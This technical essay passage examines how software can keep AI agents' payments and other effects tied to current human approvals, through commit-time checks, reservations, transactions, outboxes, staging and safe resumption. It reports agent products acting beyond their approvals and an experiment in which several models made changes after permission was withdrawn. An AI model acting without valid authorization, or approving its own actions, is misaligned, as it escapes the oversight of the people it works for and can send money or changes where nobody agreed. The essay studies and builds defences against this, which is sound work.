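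This protection is lost if the reviewer looks at one plan and Terraform carries out another. An unsaved plan is only a preview, and HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* warns that other changes may alter the result before the plan is applied. If a team approves such a preview and its software then runs `terraform apply -auto-approve`, Terraform creates a new plan and carries it out without asking for approval.

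To detect stale plans, Terraform gives each series of state records an identifier, called its lineage, and each new record in the series a higher serial number. Terraform applies a saved plan only if both values exactly match the current record's, according to an answer in HashiCorp's user forum, *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*. Suppose a manager approves a plan based on record 41, and a colleague then applies a different plan, which creates record 42. Terraform will refuse the manager's plan as stale, even if the two plans concern different servers.

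The rule is strict and can waste a reviewer's time when several plans are waiting. HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation* therefore recommends having only one plan outstanding at a time. If a team allows more, the approval has to include enough information for the software to apply the right one. HCP Terraform, the hosted version, automatically discards a saved plan if the state changes before anyone confirms it.

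The check can miss changes because it looks at Terraform's own record, not at the cloud service. In HashiCorp's tutorial *Apply Terraform configuration*, the reader saves a plan to put a file in a storage bucket, deletes the bucket by other means, and then applies the plan. Terraform's record still lists the bucket, so Terraform starts the upload and gets an error from the cloud service. That change made the action fail, but a change to a supplier's bank details might cause no error, and the money would go to the old account.

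Terraform also leaves the company to establish who approved the plan. HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* states that passing a saved plan to the command counts as approving it, so Terraform applies the plan without prompting for confirmation, even if it deletes things. An agent that can run this command can therefore supply its own approval. The company needs a separate program, which the agent cannot access, that applies a plan only after a person has approved it.

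If an apply fails partway, Terraform logs the error, saves the completed changes to the state, unlocks the state and exits. According to HashiCorp's tutorial, Terraform does not automatically roll back the completed changes. The user must resolve the error and apply the configuration again. The old plan normally can't be applied, because saving the completed changes creates a new state record with a higher serial number. Sylvain's forum post *Terraform show and Saved plan is stale (while apply is running)* describes a plan that failed partway and that Terraform still reported as stale after the run had stopped. The post concerns an old version, 1.0.9, but the result follows from the serial-number rule.

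Terraform's built-in failure clause is to stop, keep the completed changes and ask for approval again. The new plan covers only the difference between what exists and what the user wants, and a person can review it like any other plan. A payment agent could do the same by asking the manager to approve a new list of 15 invoices, with the $8,000 payment whose outcome is unclear shown separately. The agent would still have to find out what happened to that payment. Terraform can often do this for servers by querying the cloud service for what exists.

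### Checking the approval at the moment of commit

Terraform compares its records when it starts to apply a plan, and a long run leaves time for other things to change. Santos-Grueiro proposes a check at the last possible moment, which he calls *commit-time authorization*. The service that makes an effect lasting must find at least one complete and current justification for that exact effect, in the same atomic step as the change itself. A justification has five parts:

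1. The *grant* is a permission that is still in force and names the whole effect, such as the manager's approval of $5,000 to a certain supplier.
2. The *premises* are outside facts on which the permission depends, such as the version of the invoice.
3. The *dependencies* are steps that must finish first, such as a second signature.
4. The *binding* ties the permission to the request that is about to run, so that the target, the operation and the contents are the same.
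5. *Eligibility* means that the route is still open, for example because nobody has cancelled the payment run.

Santos-Grueiro puts these together in a formula. Let *J* be a justification made up of a grant *g*, premises *P*, dependencies *O*, a binding *b* and an eligibility claim *e*. Let *c* be the exact effect requested, and let *x* be that effect together with the current state of the official records. Then

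Valid(*x*, *J*) = Shape(*J*) ∧ Trusted(*J*) ∧ Coherent(*J*) ∧ Live(*g*, *c*) ∧ Current(*P*) ∧ Ready(*O*) ∧ Bound(*b*, *c*) ∧ Eligible(*e*)

The sign ∧ means "and", so one failed condition makes the justification invalid. The first three conditions check that each required part appears exactly once, comes from a source with the right to vouch for it, and belongs to the same justification as the others. The other five check the contents of the parts against the current records and the request. A company's policy can drop the premises, the dependencies or the eligibility claim where they don't apply, but it must always require a grant and a binding.

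The service may make the change if at least one of the available justifications, *S*, is valid:

Authorised(*x*, *S*) = ∃ *J* ∈ *S* : Valid(*x*, *J*)

If two managers have each approved the same payment and one withdraws their approval, the other's is still enough, provided the company's policy requires only one.

The timing of the check is as important as the list of conditions. Santos-Grueiro ran three simulated services in which somebody withdrew permission or changed a relevant fact just after a successful check. A program that rechecked the target's record and then sent the request let the improper change through in all three. When the services checked the full justification in the same step as the change, all three refused it.

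He also proved by computer that, in his model, no change can commit without a valid justification. The proof assumes that every protected change goes through the checking service, and it doesn't protect against conditions missing from the policy. If nobody lists "the invoice is undisputed" as a condition, the service will pay a disputed invoice, and the payment will count as authorised under the formula.

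### How two outdated approvals can look like a valid one

Santos-Grueiro uses a support ticket to show why Coherent(*J*), the condition that all parts belong together, is needed. A person gives approval 3 for a change while the ticket is at version 7. Somebody then edits the ticket, which moves it to version 8. A person gives approval 4 for the new version but later revokes it. Nobody has revoked approval 3.

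| Question | Approval 3 | Approval 4 | Answer if any approval will do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it still in force? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Is it for version 8, the current one? | No | Yes | Yes |

A program that checks the two conditions separately finds that both are met and changes the ticket. Both results are correct and come from genuine records, but no approval in force covers version 8. The person who gave approval 3 had not seen version 8, and permission for it has been withdrawn.

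The remedy is to label every claim with the identifier of the approval that supports it. "Still in force" then carries the identifier for approval 3, and "version 8" carries the identifier for approval 4, so the program can detect that the claims come from different approvals. This works only if the issuing services never reuse an identifier and accurately record which version each approval was for.

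The same problem could occur with invoices if a supplier corrects a bill after the manager has approved the first version. No one has shown that this failure is common, and Santos-Grueiro found it only in cases he constructed himself.

### Single-use reservations between services

When the approval is stored in the company's system but the action takes effect in another service, that service cannot check the approval and make the change in one atomic step. It can query the company's system to check that the approval is still in force, but the manager may revoke it after the response and before the change.

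Santos-Grueiro's solution is a *single-use reservation*, which works much like a cinema ticket. The steps for a payment would be:

1. The approval service checks the justification and issues a reservation. It names the grant, the policy version, the exact payment, the invoice version, an expiry time and a number that works only once.
2. The agent's software passes the reservation to the receiving service with the payment request.
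3. The receiving service checks that the reservation is genuine and unexpired, and that the payment and the invoice version match.
4. In one atomic step, it makes the payment and marks the number as used.

In simulations with separate approval and ticket services, Santos-Grueiro compared reservations with simpler checks. When the system checked only the ticket's version, it allowed the change even after somebody had revoked the approval. When it asked the approval service again before making the change, it caught an earlier revocation but missed one that came just after the service responded. With reservations, it refused the change in both cases and still allowed valid changes.

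The drawback is that a reservation can remain valid after its approval is revoked, because the receiving service doesn't check with the approval service again. In one test, the approval service issued a reservation at time 10 that was valid until time 12, and the approver revoked permission at time 11. The receiving service still accepted the reservation at time 12 and refused it from time 13.

A reservation with a lifetime of τ can be used for at most τ + 2ε after it is issued, where ε is the largest error of either service's clock. With a lifetime of ten seconds and clocks accurate to five milliseconds, a revoked permission could remain usable for up to 10.01 seconds. Immediate revocation would require a reservation that the approval service can cancel, or a joint commit by both services.

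A shorter lifetime reduces this risk but gives legitimate requests less time to finish. When 16 requests for different tickets ran at once through a single client program on a desktop computer, almost none finished within 0.1 seconds. When each request had its own client program on cloud machines, about 96% finished within 0.1 seconds and nearly all within 0.3 seconds.

The software should therefore request each invoice's reservation just before paying it. If the manager revokes the approval after the tenth payment, at most the eleventh could still go out. If the software had instead collected all 40 reservations at the start, each valid for an hour, the revocation would not stop any payments during that hour. This still requires a payment provider that accepts reservations.

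### Evidence from products and tests

Real products have acted outside their approvals. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories (public notices of flaws) for three agent products whose makers had since fixed the flaws. In 12 of them, the approval never covered what the product did. For instance, the person might have seen only part of a command or approved it for a different place. In the other five, the approval covered the action but stayed usable after something it relied on changed, such as a script or the company's policy.

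He set the selection rules before reading the notices and left out four doubtful cases. The collection shows that both kinds of failure occur outside the laboratory, but it can't show how often, and 13 of the 17 notices concern one product. It also suggests that checking for later changes is not enough, because in most of the included cases nothing had changed.

Common developer kits check only some of this when an approved action runs. Santos-Grueiro examined three:

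| Software | What it does once a person has approved |
|---|---|
| LangChain 1.4.4 | Matches decisions to waiting calls by their position in the list, and doesn't reread the approval policy or outside records |
| OpenHands SDK 1.47.0 | Runs every waiting action after confirmation, and doesn't reread them either |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.23.1 | Looks up a decision tied to the call's identifier and a fingerprint of its inputs |

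If decisions are matched to calls by position, a mix-up in the order could attach a "yes" to the wrong call. According to LangChain's documentation, developers should give decisions in the same order as the requests in the default mode. LangChain also offers a mode that handles each call separately. OpenAI's fingerprint ties a decision to a call more safely, but matching inputs do not establish that an invoice is still unpaid.

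Santos-Grueiro had five models request changes to tickets through LangChain, then altered a relevant fact before the approved call ran. LangChain made all 28 ticket changes without valid permission. With his check added, the software refused all 28 in matching runs. The models could not have prevented the ticket changes, because LangChain gave them no turn after the fact was altered and before the call ran.

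A larger experiment tested whether agents notice for themselves that permission has lapsed. The agents worked through 18 tasks on simulated services, under instructions that allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, a record's owner withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. The agent received either no sign of this, a factual notice, or a tool for looking up the current status. The table shows how many runs completed the task through an unauthorised change when the service did not check whether the change was still allowed.

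| Model | No notice | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider refused many requests under its cybersecurity rules, so Fable's results come from a selected group of runs.

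The notices clearly helped, and the three stronger models almost always followed them. Timing partly explains Qwen's 15 failures, since in 12 of them it sent the change before a notice could arrive. A status tool helps only if the agent uses it. GPT looked up the status after the change in 34 of its 36 runs, Sonnet in 12 and Qwen in none.

The agents were less at fault than the first column suggests. In 22 of the 36 runs, the agent could not have detected the change with its ordinary tools, so it could not finish the task without breaking the rule. In the other 14, it could have detected the change by rereading the records, but GPT still made an unauthorised change in eight and Gemma in 13. Each task ran only once under each condition, and the tasks were artificial, so the exact rates would probably differ in a real company.

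When the service did check, there were no unauthorised changes. This was guaranteed, because the service and the program that scored the results applied the same rule. It does not show how well the method would work with an incomplete policy or a faulty connection to the company's records. A more informative result is that the check refused none of the proper changes in the undisturbed runs of the four models other than Qwen.

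Completing a task doesn't prove that the agent had permission. Santos-Grueiro took three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a common test of agents, and withdrew permission just before the agent's first change. Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet made the change every time, and the official scoring program gave them full marks because it checked only the final database. A company that judges its agents by completed tasks could also count unauthorized changes as successes.

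Santos-Grueiro also reports a less favourable result, in which the designer of a rival method rebuilt a version of Santos-Grueiro's system and found that it allowed invalid changes in 44.5% of cases. Santos-Grueiro replies that the rebuilt version used a different policy and receiving service, and that the test included conditions that his method does not cover. The dispute shows at least that results depend heavily on the details of an installation.

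Checking at commit adds little delay. In CommitGate, Santos-Grueiro's implementation, the whole process, including the reservation and the change itself, typically took between 47 and 57 milliseconds. At that rate, the checks and records for a batch of 40 payments would take a little over two seconds, in addition to the time the payment provider takes. CommitGate took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer to admit a request than a simpler program that applied the same policy.

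## Making several steps succeed or fail together

A check at commit can stop a payment the manager never approved, but it can't make a flight and a hotel booking succeed or fail together. Databases have long had a solution for changes they store themselves, and most proposals for agents adapt that solution to changes made elsewhere.

### Inside one database

A database *transaction* is a group of changes that the database keeps atomic, meaning that either all of them take effect or none do. *Transactions*, in the manual for the open-source database PostgreSQL, adds that other transactions running at the same time can't see the intermediate states.

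Lane (2000), in *Transaction Processing in PostgreSQL*, describes how this works. Suppose the company's software records 40 payments in its ledger as one transaction:

1. The database gives the transaction a number and lists it in a status log as "in progress".
2. It writes the 40 ledger rows and labels each with that number. Other programs ignore these rows for now.
3. It changes the entry in the status log to "committed", and from that moment all 40 rows count.
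4. If the transaction crashes before step 3, the next program that comes across the rows finds a transaction that is "in progress" but no longer running. It changes the entry to "aborted", and everyone continues to ignore the rows.

The status entry is two bits long, and both bits are in the same disk sector, so a crash can't leave it half written. The database can therefore make all 40 changes take effect together by writing this one entry.

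The transaction makes the ledger atomic, but not the payments. If the software pays suppliers while the transaction is open and crashes after the twenty-fourth payment, the ledger will show none of the payments.

### Two-phase commit

*Two-phase commit* extends the idea to several systems with separate records. Suppose the company keeps its ledger and its purchasing records in two databases, and both should show the 40 invoices as paid. A program called the coordinator runs the procedure, which *Distributed Computing From First Principles* (2025) sets out roughly as follows:

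1. The coordinator asks each database whether it can commit.
2. Each database gets its changes ready and votes yes or no. A yes is binding. The database is now "prepared" and can't back out by itself.
3. If both vote yes, the coordinator tells both to commit. If either votes no, it tells both to abort.
4. Each database carries out the decision and reports back, so that the coordinator can delete its notes.

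The coordinator is the weak point. If it crashes after the ledger has voted yes, the ledger has to wait. It can't safely commit, because the purchasing database may have voted no, and it can't safely abort, because the coordinator may have sent the purchasing database a commit instruction just before the crash.

Gray and Lamport, in *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, propose replacing the single coordinator with 2*F* + 1 coordinators, which can make progress as long as *F* + 1 are working. With *F* = 1, the company runs three coordinators and can lose one. Ordinary two-phase commit is the case *F* = 0, with one coordinator and no spare. Using more coordinators requires more messages but adds no delay for writing to permanent storage.

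Waiting causes problems even when nothing has crashed. According to PostgreSQL's *PREPARE TRANSACTION* documentation, a prepared transaction keeps its locks, which stop other people from changing the same rows. If it stays open too long, it also interferes with the database's clean-up and can in extreme cases force a shutdown. Databases should therefore never be left in the prepared state while a person decides. *Beyond Memory* (2026), a design for the stored state of long-lived agents, follows this rule by placing all human interaction before the transaction begins.

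Two-phase commit requires every participant to guarantee that it can complete its step and then wait for the final instruction. A payment provider that offers a "pay" command but no "prepare" command can't do this, and adding coordinators doesn't solve the problem. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, conclude that no software above the tools can release several irreversible effects on different tools atomically. If the software crashes between two releases, it can either mark the task complete with an effect missing or cancel the task and leave an unwanted effect in place. The authors derive this limit from their definitions and leave a formal proof for future work.

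It is also hard for an agent to find out which tools can hold an effect or confirm an outcome. Trofimov and Novikov collected the descriptions of 98,291 tools from servers in the official MCP registry. MCP has four optional labels, for whether a tool only reads, whether it destroys data, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool reaches outside systems. None of them covers holding effects or confirming outcomes. About 26% of the tools had no labels at all. Excluding one publisher, which supplied almost half the tools and labelled every one, the share was 47%. Some tools may offer more than their labels show, but an agent would have to check each tool separately.

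### Reserving first and confirming later

The best substitute is a service that can hold an effect for a limited time. At check-in, for example, a hotel asks the guest's bank to *authorise* $300 on their card, which sets the money aside. At check-out, the hotel *captures* what the guest owes. If it never does, the hold eventually lapses.

Engineers call the general pattern "try-confirm-cancel". In *Tracking State Footprints*, Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2026) want outside services to adopt it for agents, so that a change stays tentative until the agent's software confirms it.

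Unlike a prepared transaction, a hold has a deadline, so a lost coordinator can't block anybody forever. But the hold may expire before the confirmation arrives. Mraz and colleagues consider it an open question how long services should keep tentative changes, since an agent's task can legitimately last for hours.

Trofimov and Novikov illustrate the benefit with an agent that has €1,500 for a trip and books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, and the total is over budget. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. If the agent had only placed holds, its software could have calculated the €1,600 total and released both.

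For the 40 invoices, the software would first ask the provider for 40 holds. If the provider refuses the twenty-fifth because the supplier has closed its account, the software cancels the other holds and nobody receives any money. If all 40 succeed, the software confirms them one by one.

The confirmations can still stop after the twenty-fourth, but the provider has already set aside the money for the other 16, so the software can confirm them later. It can also repeat a confirmation that timed out, provided the provider treats a second confirmation of the same hold as a repeat. The batch can still end up permanently part-paid if the company's software stays down until the holds expire.

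Card holds don't suit this batch because the seller normally requests both the hold and the capture. If the company paid by card, the 40 suppliers would control the confirmations. The company needs a transfer service that lets the payer create a payment and release it separately.

### Working in a private copy and queuing what goes out

If the provider can't hold payments, the company can hold them itself. For files, the agent can work in a private copy. Programmers already do this with Git, a system for tracking versions of code that lets them prepare changes separately and record them in one atomic step. Mraz and colleagues note that most other fields, such as supply-chain management and scheduling, have nothing like it.

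An *outbox* does a similar job for outgoing messages. It is a table in the company's own database where software puts messages instead of sending them directly. The invoice batch would go through it like this:

1. After the manager approves, one database transaction marks the 40 approvals as used and adds 40 payment orders to the outbox.
2. A separate program takes the orders from the outbox and sends each one to the provider with an idempotency key.
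3. When the provider confirms a payment, the program marks that order as done.

A crash during step 1 leaves no orders and no used approvals. A crash after step 1 leaves every unfinished order in the outbox, where the restarted program will find it. The company can no longer use up an approval and lose its payment order.

If the program crashes after sending an order but before marking it as sent, it will send the order again and rely on the idempotency key to prevent a second payment. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) therefore treats the outbox and repeat-safe receivers as a way to stage messages atomically and handle duplicates, not as a guarantee that effects in different systems happen exactly once.

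An outbox is weaker than a set of holds because the provider hasn't promised anything. If the 31st supplier has closed its account, the company finds out after paying the first 30. The original failure can also happen again, with 24 payments confirmed, one in doubt and 15 unsent. With an outbox, though, the company's database lists which orders are still waiting, so nobody has to rely on the agent's memory of what it did.

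The software can also protect the approved total. During recovery, the design in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) keeps charging the budget for an effect that may not have happened. The doubtful $8,000 payment therefore counts as spent, so $128,000 of the $200,000 is used. The remaining $72,000 exactly covers the 15 unsent invoices, and the software would block any attempt to pay the $8,000 again as a new payment.

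### Leaving the irreversible step until last

The weakest substitute is for the software to complete every reversible step first and take the irreversible one last. This needs no help from the provider. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent that gets the order wrong. It sends a job offer while approval of the hire is still pending, and the company then decides not to hire the candidate.

Leaving the payment until last works well when there is only one. The software can first check the invoice and the bank account, prepare the ledger entry and draft a notice to the supplier. If any of these steps fails, the company can reverse whatever has been done, and if the final step fails, at most one payment is in doubt.

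With 40 payments, 39 irreversible steps have to come before the last one. The company can reduce the damage in three ways:

- It can check all 40 accounts and the available balance before paying anyone, which catches the predictable failures.
- It can send one batch instruction if the provider guarantees that the whole batch succeeds or fails together.
- It can pay overdue invoices first, so that a batch that stops early leaves the less urgent ones.

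None of this helps if the twenty-fifth request times out unpredictably. The steps of some tasks also can't be reordered. As Trofimov and Novikov point out, an agent that negotiates for a user can't learn how the other side will react until it has sent an offer.

| Method | What the provider must offer | If the run stops after 24 of the 40 payments |
|---|---|---|
| Two-phase commit | A binding promise to pay, then a separate command to do it | The other 16 go through once the coordinator is back |
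| Reserve and confirm | Holds with a deadline | The software can confirm the other 16 until the holds expire |
| Outbox | Idempotency keys | Unfinished orders wait in the company's database, and the provider may still refuse some |
| Irreversible step last | Nothing | The 24 payments stand, and the company must work out the rest |

### Staging an agent's whole task

Few agent designs can undo an agent's actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. *Cordon* (June 2026), one of the more complete attempts, combines a private copy with an outbox and applies both to everything an agent does in one task.

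Its developers give the example of an agent that investigates a system failure. The agent reads log files that contain a secret access key, summarises them, writes a note about the repair and prepares a Slack message for the engineers. Each step is reasonable by itself, but the summary may carry the key into the message. Cordon handles the task in three stages:

1. **Prepare.** The agent works in a shadow copy of its files, and later steps see the changes there. Messages and other outward actions go into an outbox. Cordon also records which results the agent used to produce which later ones, so it can connect the Slack message to the log file with the key.
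2. **Validate.** Cordon checks the file changes, the waiting messages and the connections between them against the user's intent, the agent's permissions and the company's policy.
3. **Commit or abort.** If the task passes, Cordon copies the changes into the real files and releases the approved messages. Otherwise, it throws away the shadow copy and cancels the messages.

The developers write the condition for committing a task *T* at time *t* as

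commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*, *C*ₜ) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*)

Here *C*ₜ stands for the user's intent, the agent's permissions and the policy at that time, *E* for the outward effects, and *W* and *D* for local writes and deletions. Cordon may commit only if the task is valid, all outward effects are still waiting, and it can still restore the local files.

The formula treats files and outward effects differently. Cordon can *recover* files by discarding the shadow copy, but it can only *delay* an email or a payment. If the agent staged all 40 payments, the company could cancel the batch before the release began without having to reverse any of them, but the release could still stop partway, as with any staged batch.

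The developers tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows, which they built by combining nine kinds of existing defence with five kinds of risk. An unprotected agent caused a violation in all 45. Adapted versions of the existing defences stopped 14 violations before their effects were committed, detected five only afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45 before their effects were committed. In one case, a clean-up command stayed inside its allowed folder, but Cordon blocked it because it would have deleted more files than the policy permitted.

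The test gives good evidence that software can detect some violations only by checking the whole task. It's weak evidence of how well Cordon would work elsewhere, because its developers chose the workflows and focused on risks that Cordon is designed to detect. The test also measured whether Cordon stopped harmful tasks, not what happens when a permitted batch fails partway through its release.

A separate test measured how fast Cordon restores files after an agent's mistake. The table compares Cordon with three ways of restoring files using Git.

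| Method | Median time for the rollback | Median time for the whole recovery | Median differences left in the files | Trials in which work could continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 178.95 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 10.99 ms | 100.12 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 12.27 ms | 100.38 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 21.74 ms | 111.47 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

Cordon was the slowest when timed over the whole recovery, which includes the failed step and a check that work can continue. Its rollback is fast partly because it does more of the work beforehand. The 15 trials came from only five scripted mistakes, so they show that the method works on those five but give little evidence of how often it would fail in practice. All five involved local files, where changes can be undone.

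Cordon did not seem to hurt the agent's performance on ordinary tasks. On a standard test of customer-service tasks, the agent scored 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it, and on a set of command-line tasks it scored 100% both with and without it. When the developers had every risky action approved, the average risky workflow took about 31 seconds instead of 26. A manager who had to read a payment list would add much more than five seconds.

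### When a group of irreversible effects stops halfway

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, February 2026) describes a system that also delays effects that nobody can undo, but lets some others happen at once. The system sorts effects mainly into three classes. It carries out *reversible* effects, such as a refundable hotel booking, immediately and tries to counteract them if the task fails. It postpones *bufferable* effects, such as changes to local files. It holds back *irreversible* effects, such as emails and transfers, and tells the agent that they are queued.

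Before Atomix releases anything, the software in charge of the agent "seals" the transaction, after which nobody can add to it. Atomix then checks that no earlier work could still interfere. It gives each piece of work a number, called an epoch, and keeps a marker, called a frontier, for each resource. The frontier of a resource reaches a number only when all earlier work on that resource has finished. A sealed transaction *T* may commit only if

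frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every *r* in *R*(*T*)

where *R*(*T*) is the set of resources that the transaction read or might change, and *e*(*T*) is its highest epoch.

Suppose one agent is changing a supplier's bank details at epoch 7, and another tries to pay that supplier at epoch 8. The supplier record's frontier can't reach 8 until the first agent's work has finished, so the payment waits. If the bank details then change, Atomix aborts the payment because the second agent's information is out of date.

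Mohammadi and colleagues tested whether systems hold back irreversible effects by making tasks fail in five ways and counting the messages that were sent anyway. Atomix sent none of the 500 messages that should have been held back. A system that counteracted effects afterwards sent 400, and an agent with no protection sent all 500. Every system delivered all 500 messages that should have gone out.

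Atomix's count of zero depends on the effects being labelled correctly. When the researchers mislabelled the messages, 300 of the 500 got through. Try-confirm-cancel also let none through, but connecting the email tool took about 50 lines of code, compared with 17 for Atomix.

Atomix can't prevent partial execution when a transaction contains two or more irreversible effects, because it has to release them one after another. If the twenty-fifth payment keeps failing, Atomix stops after a limited number of attempts, marks the batch *partial-commit*, and records which payments went out and which failed. Mohammadi and colleagues accept that only the payment services could remove this problem, by supporting a joint commit. Still, "partial-commit" would accurately describe the manager's batch, unlike "completed" or "failed".

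Six months later, Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, offered a broader definition. An *agentic transaction* is a limited series of steps that an agent takes to complete a task:

τ = ⟨*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ⟩, where *r*ᵢ = (*c*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ, *f*ᵢ)

In each step, *c*ᵢ is the information and tools available to the model, *a*ᵢ is its action, and *f*ᵢ is the response. For one invoice, these could be the supplier's bill, the payment request and the provider's reply. The transaction commits only if it meets the task's conditions and breaks none of its rules. Otherwise, the system has to reverse or counteract the steps' effects so that no invalid ones remain.

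No software can promise this for payments that suppliers refuse to return. Elsewhere, Sun and colleagues use a weaker, more realistic wording that requires the system to deal only with *recoverable* effects. If a vendor calls its payment agent "transactional", the manager should therefore ask what would happen to the first 24 payments.

Sun and colleagues' system scored 74.6% on 104 data-analysis tasks, compared with 64.0% for Claude Code using the same language model. On a subset of the tasks, its score fell from 90.0% to 78.3% when failed steps could affect later ones. Discarding failed work therefore seems to help agents that analyse data, but none of these tasks involved an irreversible payment.

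### How much to approve at once

Staging lets a person approve a whole task instead of each call. This saves effort for an approver who would otherwise answer 40 prompts, but staging also has two more important advantages.

A person who sees the whole task can notice problems that aren't visible in any single call. The €900 flight and the €700 hotel each fit within a budget of €1,500, but together they exceed it. Two invoices from one supplier may each look correct until the manager sees them together and realises they are for the same delivery.

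Approving the whole task at once also makes it easier to reject. If the manager approves each payment just before it goes out and finds a serious problem at the twenty-fifth, 24 suppliers have already been paid, so per-call approval has caused a partial execution. If all 40 payments are still waiting in an outbox, the manager can reject the batch before any supplier is paid.

The main objection is that a large bundle is harder to review. One changed account number is easy to miss among 40 payments, and the approver may check the total and little else. Rejecting a bundle because of one bad line also delays the other 39, which pressures the approver to accept it. The tests of Cordon and Atomix measured what software let through, not how carefully people read, so they don't settle whether bundling weakens review.

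Cordon partly avoids the problem by dividing the work between software and a person. The software checks the whole task, while the person's approval covers only a particular action and destination within it, for a limited time. Each human decision stays small, but the person depends on the software's rules to catch problems that involve several actions.

Mohammadi and colleagues sensibly suggest that a transaction should be the smallest unit of the agent's intent whose effects must settle together under one rule. This is usually more than one call and less than a long workflow. By this standard, the flight and the hotel belong in one transaction, but the 40 invoices don't.

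The manager can still review the 40 invoices together without requiring the payments to succeed or fail together. The software could show the total and possible duplicates at the top, list the 36 payments to familiar accounts in one group, and ask for a separate decision on the four that go to new or changed accounts.

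## Pausing for approval and resuming after a crash

A manager may take an hour or a weekend to answer an approval request, and the program that runs the agent may restart or crash in the meantime. Agent frameworks, the toolkits for building agents, therefore save the run, stop it, and start it again when the answer arrives. One approval may then lead to more than one payment, depending on which steps the software repeats.

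### How a run waits for an answer

LangGraph, a framework from the company LangChain, divides an agent's work into pieces of code called *nodes*. As the run proceeds, it saves *checkpoints*, which are stored copies of the run's data and position. A node asks for approval by calling a function named `interrupt`:

1. The function stops the node by raising an exception, a signal that programs normally use for errors.
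2. LangGraph saves the run under an identifier and passes the question to the application, which shows it to the manager.
3. The run is now *parked*. If the checkpoint is in a database, no program has to keep running. LangGraph sets no deadline, so an approval that expires at 17:00 needs its own check.
4. When the manager answers, the application starts the run again with the same identifier and the answer.
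5. LangGraph loads the checkpoint and runs the node again from its first line. This time, `interrupt` returns the answer instead of stopping the node.

Because the node starts again from the top, any code before the pause runs twice. Suppose a node emails a supplier, asks the manager and then pays:

```
1  Email the supplier: "Your $8,000 is on its way"
2  Pause and ask the manager
3  The manager approves, and the node starts again
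4  Email the supplier: "Your $8,000 is on its way"
5  The pause returns "approved", and the node pays $8,000
```

The supplier gets two emails even though nothing crashed. If the node repeats the prompt until the manager gives a valid answer, each further answer sends another email.

In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a thread on LangChain's forum, a developer named Anthony reported duplicate log lines after every pause in LangGraph and asked how a node could tell that it was resuming. Another member replied that there is no supported way to tell and that the repetition is intended. They recommended moving the work done before the pause into a separate node or recording in the run's data that it is complete. Anthony's team chose separate nodes. *Eino*, CloudWeGo's manual for another agent framework, describes the same restart for versions before 0.7.0.

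The restart can also attach an answer to the wrong question, because LangGraph matches answers to questions within a node by their order. Suppose a node shows a manager the question "Pay this supplier?" if the invoice is unpaid, and then "Close this supplier's account?" The manager says yes to the payment, but a colleague pays the invoice by hand before the node restarts. The node then skips the payment question, so LangGraph uses the manager's "yes" as the answer to the second question, and the node closes the account. LangChain therefore tells developers not to skip or reorder questions within a node.

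A safer layout has one node that prepares the payment, one that only asks for approval, and one that pays. LangChain also advises rereading external data after a long pause. If a separate system stores approvals, the agent should look up the decision there and treat the manager's reply only as a sign that the manager has returned. Restoring an old checkpoint can make a used approval valid again, so the record of used approvals should be stored outside the checkpoint.

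### Six requirements for resuming

Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, sets out six requirements for frameworks that save and resume runs, and calls them the Resume Contract.

| Requirement | What it means for a payment agent |
|---|---|
| Prefix continuation | The run continues from its last saved state |
| Effect exactly-once | No payment happens twice, however often the run pauses, crashes or resumes |
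| Fork determinism | If the manager deliberately returns to a pause and gives a new answer, the new run follows the new answer |
| Checkpoint validity | The software refuses to save malformed data, such as text in place of an amount |
| Consume-once | A pause accepts one answer, and accidental repeats of it have no effect |
| Recovery determinism | Two recoveries from identical records skip and repeat the same steps |

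A framework could meet all six requirements by never resuming anything, so Khan adds that a run must eventually finish. Khan also had a program try every possible sequence of events in a simplified model of a framework. The program found no violations in 7.4 million distinct states, which shows that the requirements are compatible with each other but not whether real frameworks meet them.

Despite its name, "effect exactly-once" means that a task's effect happens at most once. A deliberate new run, or "fork", has its own count. A payment counts as soon as it happens, even if its confirmation gets lost. A framework can't detect such a payment from its own records, so Khan relies on idempotency keys to handle it.

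"Consume-once" has two parts. If *c*(*i*) is the number of times that a run uses the answer to pause *i*, then *c*(*i*) ≤ 1. In addition, an accidental repeat of a used answer must not cause any effect. The two parts are different because an approval can be used twice while the payment happens once:

1. The manager approves the $8,000 payment, and a network fault delivers the click to two of the company's servers.
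2. Both servers look up the pause and find it still waiting for an answer.
3. The first server uses the approval and pays.
4. The second server also uses the approval and sends the same payment with the same idempotency key.
5. The provider recognises the key and returns the first payment's confirmation.

Now *e* = 1 and *c* = 2. The supplier has the right amount and the bank statement matches the invoice, but the approval trail shows a single-use approval used twice. An auditor who compares the trail with the payments will find a use with no matching payment and may look for a missing $8,000. The second server also continues the run, so a later step without a key, such as a notice to the supplier, can happen twice.

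Khan built a similar case into the model, in which the software, rather than the provider, returns a saved result. Only the limit on uses failed, and every other requirement held in all 95 states the model could reach. A team that counts only payments will therefore miss this fault.

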